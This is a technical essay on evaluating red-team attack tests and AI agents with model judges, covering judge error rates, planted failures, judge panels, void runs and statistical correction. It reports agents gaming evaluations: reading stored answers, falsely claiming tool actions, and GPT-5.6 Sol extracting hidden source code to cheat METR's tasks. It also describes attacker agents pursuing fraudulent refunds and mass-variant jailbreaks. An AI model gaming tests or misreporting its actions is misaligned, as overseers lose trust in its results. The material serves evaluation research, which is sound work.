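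A judge's errors are probably not independent from one attempt to the next. When Caldwell and colleagues had each judge grade the same record five times, its verdicts were mostly consistent. If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of failed results and always repeats its verdict, submitting the same failed result four times leaves the chance of a false acceptance at 20%. New attempts give the judge new chances to err, but some scenarios are more misleading than others. If the judge accepts 40% of failures in half the scenarios and none in the rest, its average is still 20%, but after four failed attempts per scenario it has wrongly accepted at least one in 44% of scenarios, compared with 59% if its errors were independent. An attacker that learns from the judge's scores can raise that figure again.

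A rule that one success is enough also makes wrongly accepted failures harder to correct than missed successes. If a judge misses a real success, the attacker may succeed again and get credit on a later try, but if the judge accepts a failure, the run ends and no later verdict can correct it. More tries therefore make acceptance more likely, even when the judge is equally likely to make either mistake.

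*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows the effect in practice. One attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of the same request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. Under the same assumptions, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would count the attack as successful 63% of the time even if all 10,000 replies were harmless. For the smallest target, a Gemma model with one billion parameters, this attack had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed.

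The researchers also found little sign that other attacks produced more harmful replies as they ran longer, since human ratings stayed largely flat as the attacks were refined. When a persistent attacker seems to wear down a target, part of the effect may therefore come from the judge having more chances to make a mistake.

### Judges that are too strict

Judges also make the opposite error, and sometimes the same judge makes both. Outside the debates, the judge model that Nöther and colleagues tested mostly scored attacks too low. In one case, the objective was to have an agent ask someone for credit card details. The agent asked for payment information instead, and the judge rejected the attack as unsuccessful. Making this judge stricter everywhere would have improved the debate results and worsened the others.

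Some judges add conditions of their own. One requirement in *PentestJudge* was that the agent not repeat scans unnecessarily, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent for scanning too little. Another prohibited guessing passwords by brute force, but some judges failed the agent for working out passwords from stored data, which the human experts considered a different technique. More specific wording fixed both problems. Wahi reports a contract review in which the agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term, but the judge failed it because it hadn't flagged a stray semicolon.

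Safety training could add to this strictness in attack tests. A judge has to read the most harmful replies closely, and a model trained to avoid such material may refuse to score them. How often judges refuse is unclear, but providers' safeguards already obstruct this kind of testing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful material for judgment often led to account suspensions. The tone of a reply can also mislead a safety judge. The paper cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showing that adding an apology to the start of a reply could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. A target that apologises and then complies with the attacker might therefore look safer than it is.

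A refusal to score becomes more damaging if the software replaces it with a number. In one of Wahi's early experiments, an automatic revision deleted the rubric from the judge's prompt, and the judge returned prose without scores. The software silently entered a 3 each time. Because the human scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual scores of 4 and 5, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. A judge that refused to score could produce the same result.

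Recording a judge's refusals as missing scores prevents invented scores but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed and the judge refuses to score the 10 most harmful successes. Counting those refusals as failed attacks gives a success rate of 10%. Leaving them out gives 10 out of 90, or 11%, still far below the true 20%. The refusals are concentrated among the successes, so a person or a different judge has to score the replies the judge refused.

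## Choosing a judge and testing it before the run

A judge's errors can affect only the questions it answers, so a designer should first work out which questions don't need a model. In the refund test, one such question is whether the customer received money.

### Checks that need no judge

A deterministic check is an ordinary program that always gives the same answer for the same record. It can look up a value in a database, search the log for an executed action, or run tests on code that an agent wrote. For the refund test, it looks for a payment of the right amount to the right customer, and nothing either agent writes can change the result. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) similarly defines the success of an attack on an agent with tools by whether the agent executed the prohibited action.

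Programs can also catch false claims. One of the medical agents that Bousetouane tested said it had escalated a patient's case and added a clinical note, but the log showed neither tool call. The jurors treated this as a soft failure, and the agent's final score was still 7.4 out of 10 with a small model running the test and 7.8 with a large one. That score averages five qualities, so good marks for privacy can offset an escalation that never happened. A program that required both calls would have marked the run as a failure.

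If a program and a model disagree, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* lets the program's rejection override the model's approval, but never the reverse. Wahi's records from about 50 rounds of automatic prompt revision show why. The safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had passed a model's review and then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewing model had only read the changes, which couldn't show how the revised prompt would behave.

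### What these checks miss

A payment record shows that a refund arrived, but not whether the agent read out another customer's address during the conversation. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, argue that evaluators need evidence about the process as well as the final output, such as whether the agent kept to its constraints. Programs can supply some of that evidence, such as whether the agent looked up the purchase date before it paid, but they are much worse at recognising a paraphrase of the shop's internal note.

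A check can also miss a successful attack. If the refund tool is broken, the target may agree to a fraudulent refund and call the tool, but no money moves. A check that reads only the payment record would count this as resistance, so the check should record attempted calls separately from completed ones.

Strict checks reject good work too. One of Wahi's compared the words an agent quoted from a contract, *A*, with those a human reviewer had marked, *B*, and required

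|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*| ≥ 0.5.

If the reviewer marked 60 different words and the agent quoted only the 25 that mattered, the agent scores 25/60, or 0.42, and fails. Another agent returned correct answers as a list, and the scoring script crashed because it expected a different format.

The reference answers may be wrong. In the same project, a program that imported human decisions marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses therefore lost marks. The designer should read a sample of the check's acceptances and rejections before trusting either.

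Some outcomes, such as the target writing a forbidden text, leave no state to look up, so a person or a model has to read the output.

### The model and the rubric

For those questions, the designer should try several judge models on the same labelled cases, including at least one from a different family than the target. In Bousetouane's main comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 tested agents built on GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 tested agents built on Claude. This stops a model from judging itself, but the two can still share blind spots.

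Bousetouane also replaced the large models with a small one, Gemma 4B. In seven of eight combinations of agent and domain, the score changed by at most 0.4 points out of 10. In the eighth, a customer-service agent scored 9.0 with Gemma and 6.6 with the large model. Bousetouane suggests that the small model missed subtle failures, such as an agent disclosing restricted billing details inside a fictional story. Gemma also ran the attack in this configuration, so unless both models scored the same conversations, some of the gap may come from weaker attacks. Even close agreement between a small and a large judge doesn't show that either is right.

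The rubric needs the most detail at the boundary that decides the result. Owiredu-Ashley's judges disagreed mostly about whether a reply was a hard refusal (1) or a soft refusal (2). One reply received 1, 2 and 1 because only one judge thought it acknowledged the topic. Since an attack succeeded only at 4 or above, clearer wording at the boundary between 1 and 2 couldn't have changed the success rate. A designer with limited time should instead write examples for the boundary between 3 and 4, and ask judges to give their reasons before the score.

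### A test set with planted failures

To test a judge, people label a set of finished runs without seeing its verdicts. Two people should label each run, and when they disagree, the criterion probably needs clearer wording. Ordinary runs may contain few failures, or only obvious ones, so the designer adds some deliberately.

A planted failure starts as a real run in which the refund went through. The designer changes one decisive fact and everything that depends on it, including the payment record and the tool results. The correct verdict is then known in advance. Planted successes are useful as well, because a judge can also reject good results:

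| Planted case | Correct verdict | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The request enters a queue, and the agent says the refund is complete | No refund | Accepting a claim as an outcome |
| The refund tool runs with an amount of $0 | No refund | Checking the action but not its value |
| The money goes to another customer | No refund | Checking the amount but not the recipient |
| The payment goes out, and the shop reverses it two messages later | No refund | Stopping at the first sign of success |
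| The agent apologises, says it can't help, and then pays | Refund | Judging by tone |

The planted transcripts need to look like the rest. If they all use the same customer name or contain a contradiction left over from editing, the judge may react to that instead of to the missing refund.

The designer should also reserve part of the collection and not use it while adjusting the prompt. As the previous section described, Wahi's judge did much better on the cases used for tuning than on the others. The reserved part has to be large enough to be informative. Most of Wahi's test suites for agents had fewer than 20 cases, too few for Wahi to reserve any. Except for the largest suite, which had 100 cases, the suites with a reserved part kept only four to eight cases in it, so a single case moved the score by 12 to 25 percentage points.

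Planted failures are different from what Wahi calls canary cases, which no honest agent can pass. The first canary was created by accident, when the reference answer for one case in a suite of 47 contract cases treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Agents that had found the stored answers passed all 47. After Wahi removed their access to the answers, the score fell to 68.1%. A canary shows that an agent has seen the answers, but it is little help in testing whether the judge can recognise a bad result.

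### Sensitivity and specificity

Two of the shares from the previous section have standard names. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge accepts (*v*⁺), and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects (*v*⁻). The false-acceptance rate is 1 minus the specificity. Overall agreement, the figure that developers most often report, combines the two. If *g* is the share of real successes in the test set,

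agreement = *g* × sensitivity + (1 − *g*) × specificity.

As the programming feedback showed, specificity hardly counts when failures are rare. Suppose the customers in the refund test are honest, and people label 200 runs. The agent really solved the problem in 190 of them and failed in 10:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted, out of 190 | 188 | 176 | 190 |
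| Failures rejected, out of 10 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Overall agreement | 95.5% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 98.9% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Specificity | 30% | 90% | 0% |

Judge A has the highest overall agreement, but it misses seven of the ten failures. Judge B has lower overall agreement than a program that accepts every run. If both judges kept these rates in an attack test where 20 of 100 attempts succeed, A would report about 76 successes and B about 27.

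Ten failures are too few for a firm conclusion. A's three rejections out of ten are compatible with a true specificity anywhere from 7% to 65%, and B's nine out of ten with 55% to nearly 100% (95% confidence intervals). If the designer adds 40 planted failures, and A rejects 12 of them while B rejects 36, the estimates stay at 30% and 90%, but the intervals narrow to about 18–45% and 78–97% and no longer overlap.

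The designer shouldn't calculate overall agreement on the enlarged set, because the planted cases make its share of failures artificial. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that share, but they do depend on how hard the cases are. For example, a judge that catches every $0 refund may still accept every queued request. The designer should therefore report results for each kind of planted case separately, and combine them with results for the natural failures only if the judge does about equally well on both.

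The problem is reversed in an attack test with few successes. If 2% of attempts succeed, a judge that marks every attempt as a failure still agrees with people 98% of the time, so the set used to test the judge needs planted successes to expose the error.

### What three judges can gain

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept a share α of failures, independently of one another, and the majority decides. At least two must be wrong for a failure to pass, which happens with probability

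3α²(1 − α) + α³.

For α = 0.2, this is 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4%. If the three always make the same mistakes, the panel accepts 20% of failures, just like a single judge. The voting rule matters too. If each judge also accepts 90% of real successes, the rates are:

| Rule | Failures accepted | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 90% |
| Two of three, independent errors | 10.4% | 97.2% |
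| All three, independent errors | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Three judges that always agree | 20% | 90% |

A majority vote raises the error rate when each judge is wrong more often than right. Most judges in the study of programming feedback accepted over 75% of the invalid comments. Three independent judges that each accept 75% of invalid comments would accept 84% of them by majority vote.

Real panels fall between independence and complete overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the average correlation between the errors of nine judges at ρ = 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

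*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of judges on the panel. For *k* = 9, it gives 2.18. With the same average correlation, three judges would be worth 1.68, so tripling the panel adds only half an independent judge. No number of additional judges could take the total past 1/ρ, or 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

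The formula measures how much information an average of the votes carries, so it doesn't directly give the majority's error rate. For a rough estimate in the refund test, assume that the three judges give one shared verdict on 39% of failures and decide independently on the rest. The majority then wrongly accepts about 14% of failures, which is better than the 20% for a single judge but well above the 10.4% for three independent judges.

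*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors, though family made a measurable difference on one dataset. Results also looked more certain when every vote was treated as separate evidence. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once. A designer who has three judges score 100 refund runs therefore has 100 observations rather than 300.

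### Where Owiredu-Ashley's judges agreed

All three of Owiredu-Ashley's judges gave 4 or more to each of the four successful attacks. They all gave 5 to three of the attacks, and they gave the fourth 4, 5 and 4. Any one of the judges alone would therefore have found the same four successes. The panel could have changed the total only by outvoting a lone judge who scored another attack as a success.

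Owiredu-Ashley reports that in several other rounds, individual scores would have produced false positives or false negatives, and that the median prevented both. By the panel's own standard, there can't have been any false negatives, since no judge missed any of the four successes. The median may have prevented some false positives, but confirming that an outvoted judge was wrong requires a human label.

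Most scores were 1 or 2, so the judges' agreement came largely from obvious refusals. That agreement is little evidence of how they would score a partly harmful reply, and four successes are too few to show it.

### Three instructions for one model

Bousetouane's panel varies the instructions instead of the model. A rigorous juror applies strict standards of evidence, a lenient one gives credit for partial progress and reasonable intent, and a contrarian one looks for hidden failures. Each scores every quality from 0 to 10. The median becomes the final score, with a confidence of

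*C* = 1 − (highest score − lowest score) / 10.

The software also records a dissent when a juror's score is well below the median. It gives a separate warning when the scores for all the qualities are high and nearly identical, which may mean the attack was weak or the jurors weren't distinguishing between the qualities.

A panel of lenient, rigorous and contrarian jurors can reveal that a verdict depends on strictness. The same model normally plays all three, so the panel can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If none of the jurors notices that a refund went to the wrong customer, they will agree with high confidence. Taking the median score may also make two jurors redundant. If the lenient juror always scores two points above the rigorous one and the contrarian always scores one point below it, the rigorous juror's score is always the median.

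High confidence is even harder to interpret after the jurors have had a discussion. Suppose they first give 9, 6 and 5, so *C* is 0.6. If they then read one another's reasons and all settle on 8, *C* rises to 1 even though nobody has found new evidence.

### What happens when judges debate

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion makes judges less biased. A judge compared two answers, and a critic whose instructions encouraged disagreement responded with its own assessment. The judge could then revise its verdict, for up to three rounds. The tests covered four models from 2024 and early 2025 on two sets of more than 400 comparisons each.

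The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when a comparison was repeated with one change. The change was either swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one of them, claiming that most people preferred one, or telling the judge to reason through the task first. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, its consistency after a swap fell from 82% to 72% in the first round and stayed there. The size of the drop varied between pairs of models, but consistency generally didn't recover in later rounds.

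Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. The consistency rate can't fully establish this, because debate may also make verdicts more random, which lowers the rate even if the judge favours neither position. Asking for reasons first may also change a verdict for the better. To separate these effects, they could have run each debate twice with identical input and subtracted the changes that occurred between the identical runs.

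As an alternative, they tested a meta-judge, which reads several independent verdicts and then picks one or writes its own. It typically lost no more than 2% in consistency compared with a single judge. With four verdicts to read, GPT-4o-mini's consistency after a swap rose from 79% to 85% on one dataset.

The choice of critic also mattered. GPT-4o-mini's consistency on the other dataset fell from 79% to 67% after one round with a copy of itself as critic. With a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers, consistency was 82% after one round and 83% after three. For Llama 3.3, the same modified critic produced almost no gain on one dataset and a small loss on the other.

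This doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge can be consistently wrong, but it is still a good reason to collect independent votes first and to treat debate as an addition that needs its own test. The designer can run the whole panel on the labelled cases, once with independent votes and once with discussion, and compare sensitivity and specificity.

### Separating the facts from the verdict

Wahi proposes a different use of several models, in which they do different jobs. A single judge has to gather the facts, see what speaks for and against the work, and decide. Wahi argues that it tends to do only the favourable part properly. The proposal, written for code reviews, divides the work among four roles:

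| Role | In a code review | In the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Lists facts, such as whether the program releases the memory it reserves, without scoring them | Lists payments, tool calls and claims about them |
| Advocate | Argues for the highest score the list supports | Argues that the attacker got a refund |
| Challenger | Argues against it and names defects that limit the score | Argues that no refund went out and names the missing payment |
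| Adjudicator | Checks the Challenger's findings against the list, writes reasons and then scores | Does the same |

The Examiner goes first and lists facts without giving a score, because a model that has already reached a verdict may look only for facts that support it. The other three must base their arguments on that list.

The Challenger's findings trigger fixed caps on the scores. A confirmed memory leak or unhandled failure limits the robustness score to 2 out of 5, and a program written in a single file can score at most 2 for maintainability. If any quality scores 3 or less, the overall score can't be higher than that. The Challenger has to show that a defect exists, but neither it nor the Adjudicator may decide that a confirmed defect is unimportant.

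Wahi hasn't tested the full design and makes no claim about its performance. The closest evidence is that when Wahi added caps to a single judge's rubric, the judge's scores came no closer to the reference scores. The judge could have ignored the caps or failed to recognise the defects, and separate roles might help with either problem. But the Adjudicator is also a language model, and if it mistakes discarded errors for careful programming, as Wahi's judge once did, no cap will be applied.

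The Adjudicator could at least leave the arithmetic to software. It would answer yes or no for each defect, and a program would set the score to the lower of the Adjudicator's figure and the cap. In the refund test, a program can also check the payment directly, so no model has to decide whether the cap applies. Wahi warns that four roles need four model calls instead of one, and that debate may raise confidence without improving accuracy.

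### Do caps only exchange one error for another?

A cap triggered by certain defects can only lower a score. Like a stricter pass mark, it can prevent false acceptances but can also reject real successes. Whether it works better than a stricter pass mark depends on how reliably those defects distinguish failures from successes.

Suppose a judge accepts 90 of 100 successes and 20 of 100 failures. A cap then applies to 80% of the accepted failures and 5% of the accepted successes, so the judge now accepts 4 failures and about 86 successes. The cap has added information, because under the signal-detection model from the previous section, raising the pass mark until the judge accepted only 4 failures would leave it accepting about 65 successes.

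If the Challenger guesses instead, and the cap applies to half of everything the judge accepted, 10 failures and 45 successes are still accepted. This halves the false acceptances, but a stricter pass mark could do the same while keeping about 80 successes. The cap would look like an improvement only if false acceptances were the sole measure.

Wahi's rule for the overall score increases the effect of mistakes. If the caps on robustness and maintainability are each wrongly applied to 5% of good programs, independently, about 10% of good programs end up with an overall score of 2 or less. One mistaken finding is enough to lower the overall score this far, and the Advocate can't offset it with evidence about anything else.

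A useful trial would compare four versions on the same labelled cases: a single judge without caps, a single judge with caps, the four roles without caps, and the four roles with caps. This would show whether any gain comes from dividing the work or from the caps. The designer should also check whether the original judge, given a stricter pass mark, could match each version's specificity while accepting as many real successes. If it could, the extra roles aren't worth running.

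## Checking a finished run and correcting its result

Suppose the refund test has run 200 times against one target, and the judge has counted 60 successes, or 30%. In 40 runs the attacker left its role before it seriously tried to get the money, and the judge counted none of those as a success. In the other 160 runs the attacker obtained the refund 40 times, so the true success rate for valid runs is 25%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% on these runs, so it counted 36 of the 40 real refunds and 24 of the 120 failures as successes. The reviewer starts with only the judge's count of 60 and the logs, and has to work out the rest.

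### What the log has to contain

Checking a finished run takes more than a record of the conversation, because the judge may have worked from something else. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the grader's input, rubric and decision along with the agent's final answer.

Owiredu-Ashley's log comes close to this. For each round, it records the attacker's message, the target's reply, each judge's score and reasons, the largest gap between scores, and flags for attacker refusals and for judges that scored their own replies. The published list of fields doesn't include the exact history sent to each model, which a reviewer needs to find swapped labels or leaked text. The judges' raw replies are also worth keeping, because two of about 336 were cut off, and the software recovered their scores but lost the reasons.

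| Failure | Signs in the log | Fields that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker left its role | It thanks the shop, offers help, refuses to write, or stops mentioning the refund | Every attacker message, its role prompt, a refusal flag |
| The software swapped the labels | The history sent to an agent ends with that agent's own message | The exact text sent to each model |
| Information leaked | A private fact appears in an opening message, or a success comes suspiciously fast | The exact text sent, tool calls and results, files opened, memory read |
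| The judge accepted a weak result | The verdict is yes but the shop's records show no payment | The judge's input, rubric version, raw reply and recorded score, and the payment record |
| The test environment broke | Tools time out, logins fail, or many runs get the same default score | Errors, retries, settings, model versions |

### Marking void runs before reading the verdicts

The rule for voiding runs should be written down before the first run. For the refund test, the rule could be that a run is void if the attacker refuses or leaves its role before clearly asking for the refund, or if a fault in the refund tool makes payment impossible. Requiring a minimum number of messages would be a bad rule, because it would exclude quick successes like most of Owiredu-Ashley's.

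*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes such a check for agents that answer questions from company data. Before scoring an answer, the evaluation checks the run for hard errors, early refusals and failed logins, and confirms that it used real data. Otherwise, a broken environment could be mistaken for bad behaviour by the agent.

In an attack test, the software has to distinguish the target's refusals, which are results, from the attacker's, which may void the run. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" should therefore cover only the attacker's messages, and it will still miss some refusals. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, began with such a search on cybersecurity tests and found that models refused in too many different ways for it to work. They replaced it with a model that sorted whole transcripts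 into four classes, from no refusal to complete refusal. When they checked its output, they found that some agents had abandoned the task by claiming it was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to their definition of refusal.

Before that change, the classifier had agreed with one researcher's labels on 99% of 400 transcripts. Drift is harder to define than refusal, so a reviewer shouldn't expect the same accuracy for it. The reviewer should also check runs that the classifier didn't flag, since any missed cases would be among them.

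The reviewer who marks runs as void shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, because an unconvincing attack looks more like drift once the reviewer knows it failed. If the reviewer also discarded 20 ordinary failures for that reason, the true rate would appear to be 40/140, or 28.6%, even though the judge made no mistakes.

Attackers that leave partway through need a different treatment, because their runs contain some evidence. Suppose all 40 had left after the fifth round, when 20 of the 200 runs had already succeeded, and that 20 of the remaining 140 succeeded later. Dropping the 40 would still give 25%. But a run that succeeds early ends before the attacker can drift, so only runs that have resisted so far can become void, and dropping them throws that resistance away. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study early, and their usual method multiplies the rates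 for each stage:

1 − (1 − 20/200)(1 − 20/140) = 22.9%.

This assumes that the attackers that left were no less likely to succeed later than those that stayed.

### Looking for leaks and reading transcripts

The marker search described earlier can run over the finished logs automatically. A person should also look for information that nobody thought to mark. In AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful agent behaviour, error messages showed the target a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues report that this was discovered only later.

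The leak can also be in the software that runs the agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that one agent in tau-bench's official code had real test questions among the worked examples in its prompt. The researchers noticed this only after finishing the runs, and removed that agent from their analysis.

A leak confined to a few runs voids those runs. If the leak came through shared memory or a prompt that every run used, the designer has to fix it and repeat the test. In the worked example, the search finds no leak.

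The reviewer then reads transcripts from every outcome class: accepted, rejected and void. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding close decisions, runs near the message limit, and successes that took unusually few steps. Failures usually get the most attention because people want to know what went wrong, but reading mainly failures skews the correction.

Kirgis and colleagues' review of tau-bench's airline tasks may have missed faults that let bad agents pass. The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, a search that finds faults that block good agents, although they then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions and database errors. When they removed those tasks, the average share that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only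 about 1.6% on the removed tasks.

### Rechecking the judge

Before the test, people had labelled 100 earlier runs. The judge had accepted 27 of the 30 successes and rejected 56 of the 70 failures. To check whether those error rates still hold, two people label 25 of the 60 accepted runs and 25 of the 100 rejected ones, again without seeing the verdicts. They find 15 real refunds among the accepted runs and 1 among the rejected ones.

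To calculate the judge's error rates from these 50 runs, we have to weight them, because the sample contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs and the full test doesn't. Each accepted run in the sample represents 60/25 = 2.4 runs, and each rejected one represents 100/25 = 4. With those weights, the 160 valid runs contain 36 accepted refunds, 24 accepted failures, 4 rejected refunds and 96 rejected failures. Sensitivity is then 36/40, or 90%, and specificity is 96/120, or 80%, as before. Without the weights, we would get an incorrect sensitivity of 15/16, or 94%, and an incorrect specificity of 24/34, or 71%.

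The match is uncertain. One of the 25 rejected runs in the sample contained a real refund, so the total among all 100 rejected runs could be anywhere from 1 to about 18 (95% confidence interval), and the judge may have missed far more than 4. A careful reviewer would label more of the rejected runs to narrow this range.

### Removing the void runs and correcting the rate

An earlier formula gave the share of results that a judge accepts, here called *p*, from the true success rate, θ, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Solving it for θ gives

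θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review its use in medicine in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

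| Void runs | Judge's errors | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Uncorrected | 60/200 | 30% |
| Removed | Uncorrected | 60/160 | 37.5% |
| Kept | Corrected | (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 | 14.3% |
| Removed | Corrected | (0.375 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 | 25% |

The raw rate was 5 points too high. Removing the void runs made it 12.5 points too high, because those runs had partly offset the judge's 24 false acceptances.

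Correcting only for the judge's errors gives a rate 10.7 points too low. The formula assumes that the judge wrongly accepts 20% of all failures, but the judge accepted none of the void runs, since an attacker that thanks the shop and leaves doesn't look successful. The formula therefore subtracts false acceptances that never happened. Relabelling every run by hand but leaving the void ones in would give 40/200, or 20%, which is as far from the true rate as the raw rate was.

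A lenient judge can make the raw rate too low as well as too high. Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. Here that threshold is 0.2/0.3, or 67%. If the target gave refunds in 90% of valid runs, the raw rate from the same judge would be 83%.

### What the void runs might have shown

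The 25% success rate is for the 160 valid runs. To apply it to all 200, the reviewer has to assume that the 40 void runs would have succeeded at the same rate. Without that assumption, the rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 20% (40/200), if every void run would have failed, to 40% (80/200), if every one would have succeeded.

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of void runs, which is 20 points here. Using an attacker that keeps to its role can narrow the gap, but labelling more runs or using a better judge can't. The upper bound is often implausibly high. If the logs show that the target was refusing firmly when the attacker gave up, most of those attacks would probably have failed even if the attacker had continued.

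The bounds are most useful for comparing targets. Suppose a second target has only 10 void runs and 57 true successes in the other 190, a rate of 30%. Its bounds are 28.5% and 33.5%, both inside those of the first target. The void runs alone could therefore reverse the order of the two targets, even though the second looks weaker at 30% against 25%.

### How METR's exclusion rule changed its result

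METR (2026) faced a similar decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

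| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same attempts by the same model thus gave results that differ at least 24-fold. Discarding the disputed attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. Removing void runs from an attack test can likewise strip out data on the hardest scenarios, if those are where the attacker most often leaves its role.

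METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so it had a reason, independent of the result, to put 11.3 hours first. It still published all three figures and considers none of them a robust measurement. Cheating also differs from attacker drift in that the tested model did it. Counting cheating as a failure is defensible because the model didn't solve the task as instructed, whereas attacker drift is no evidence of how well the target would have resisted.

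### Too few labels

The correction treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but people estimate them from a limited number of labels. Edwards and colleagues give the variance as

Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀] / *J*²,

where *n* is the number of valid runs, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are sensitivity and specificity, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of labelled successes and failures, and *J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1. With 160 runs and the 100 earlier labels, the 95% interval around 25% runs from about 10% to 40%. Treating the error rates as exact would narrow it to 14–36%, which is too confident. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's precision on the assumption that the labelled sample and the test are independent, so the formula suits labels from earlier runs better than labels from the test itself.

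The corrected result can be fragile, as a medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from measuring the test's specificity on only 32 uninfected people. One more false positive among them would have made the estimate negative.

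Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common. In the refund test, any observed rate below 20% would produce one. A frequent remedy is to report zero instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it applies the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two review comments are similar, using error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs for 65,704 pairs. Reporting zero avoids an impossible figure, but the reviewer should still mention the negative estimate, because it may mean that the error rates don't fit the test.

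With the refund test's figures, the corrected result would be most precise if the new labels covered four failures for each success. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

Human labels sometimes give a more precise estimate of the success rate on their own than when they are used to correct the judge's verdicts. If a test had thousands of valid runs and people labelled 100 chosen at random, the labels alone would estimate the success rate to within 8.5 percentage points either way. Using the same labels for the standard correction would give a margin of 10.6 points, even with the judge's verdicts on thousands more runs. The correction is worth using mainly when the labels already exist from earlier tests.

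Another method, called PPI++, starts from the labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

θ = *y* + λ(*p* − *p*ₗ).

Here *y* is the success rate according to the labels, *p*ₗ is the share of the labelled runs that the judge accepted, and λ is the weight given to the judge. Suppose people label 50 runs at random and find 14 successes (28%). The judge accepted 21 of those 50 (42%) but only 37.5% of all valid runs, so the sample evidently contains too many runs that look successful. With λ = 0.56, the best value for this judge, the estimate falls from 28% to 25.5%. In the larger test with 100 labels, this method would have a margin of about 6.6 points. For only 160 runs, though, it may be simpler for people to label them all.

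### A judge whose errors differ between targets

Lee and colleagues point out that the standard correction still works if the share of successes changes between the labelled runs and the test. This requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the attack succeeded. If a target's style also affects the verdict, error rates measured on one target are wrong for another.

Suppose a second target also has a true success rate of 25% but writes more plainly, so the judge's specificity on its replies is 90%. The judge then reports a success rate of 30% for this target and 37.5% for the first. Correcting both with the first target's error rates gives 14.3% and 25%. The correction widens the false gap from 7.5 points to 10.7 because it divides every difference by *J*, which is 0.7.

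Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The standard correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, and the whole 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, had the wrong sign. Mistral barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (*J* = 0.38).

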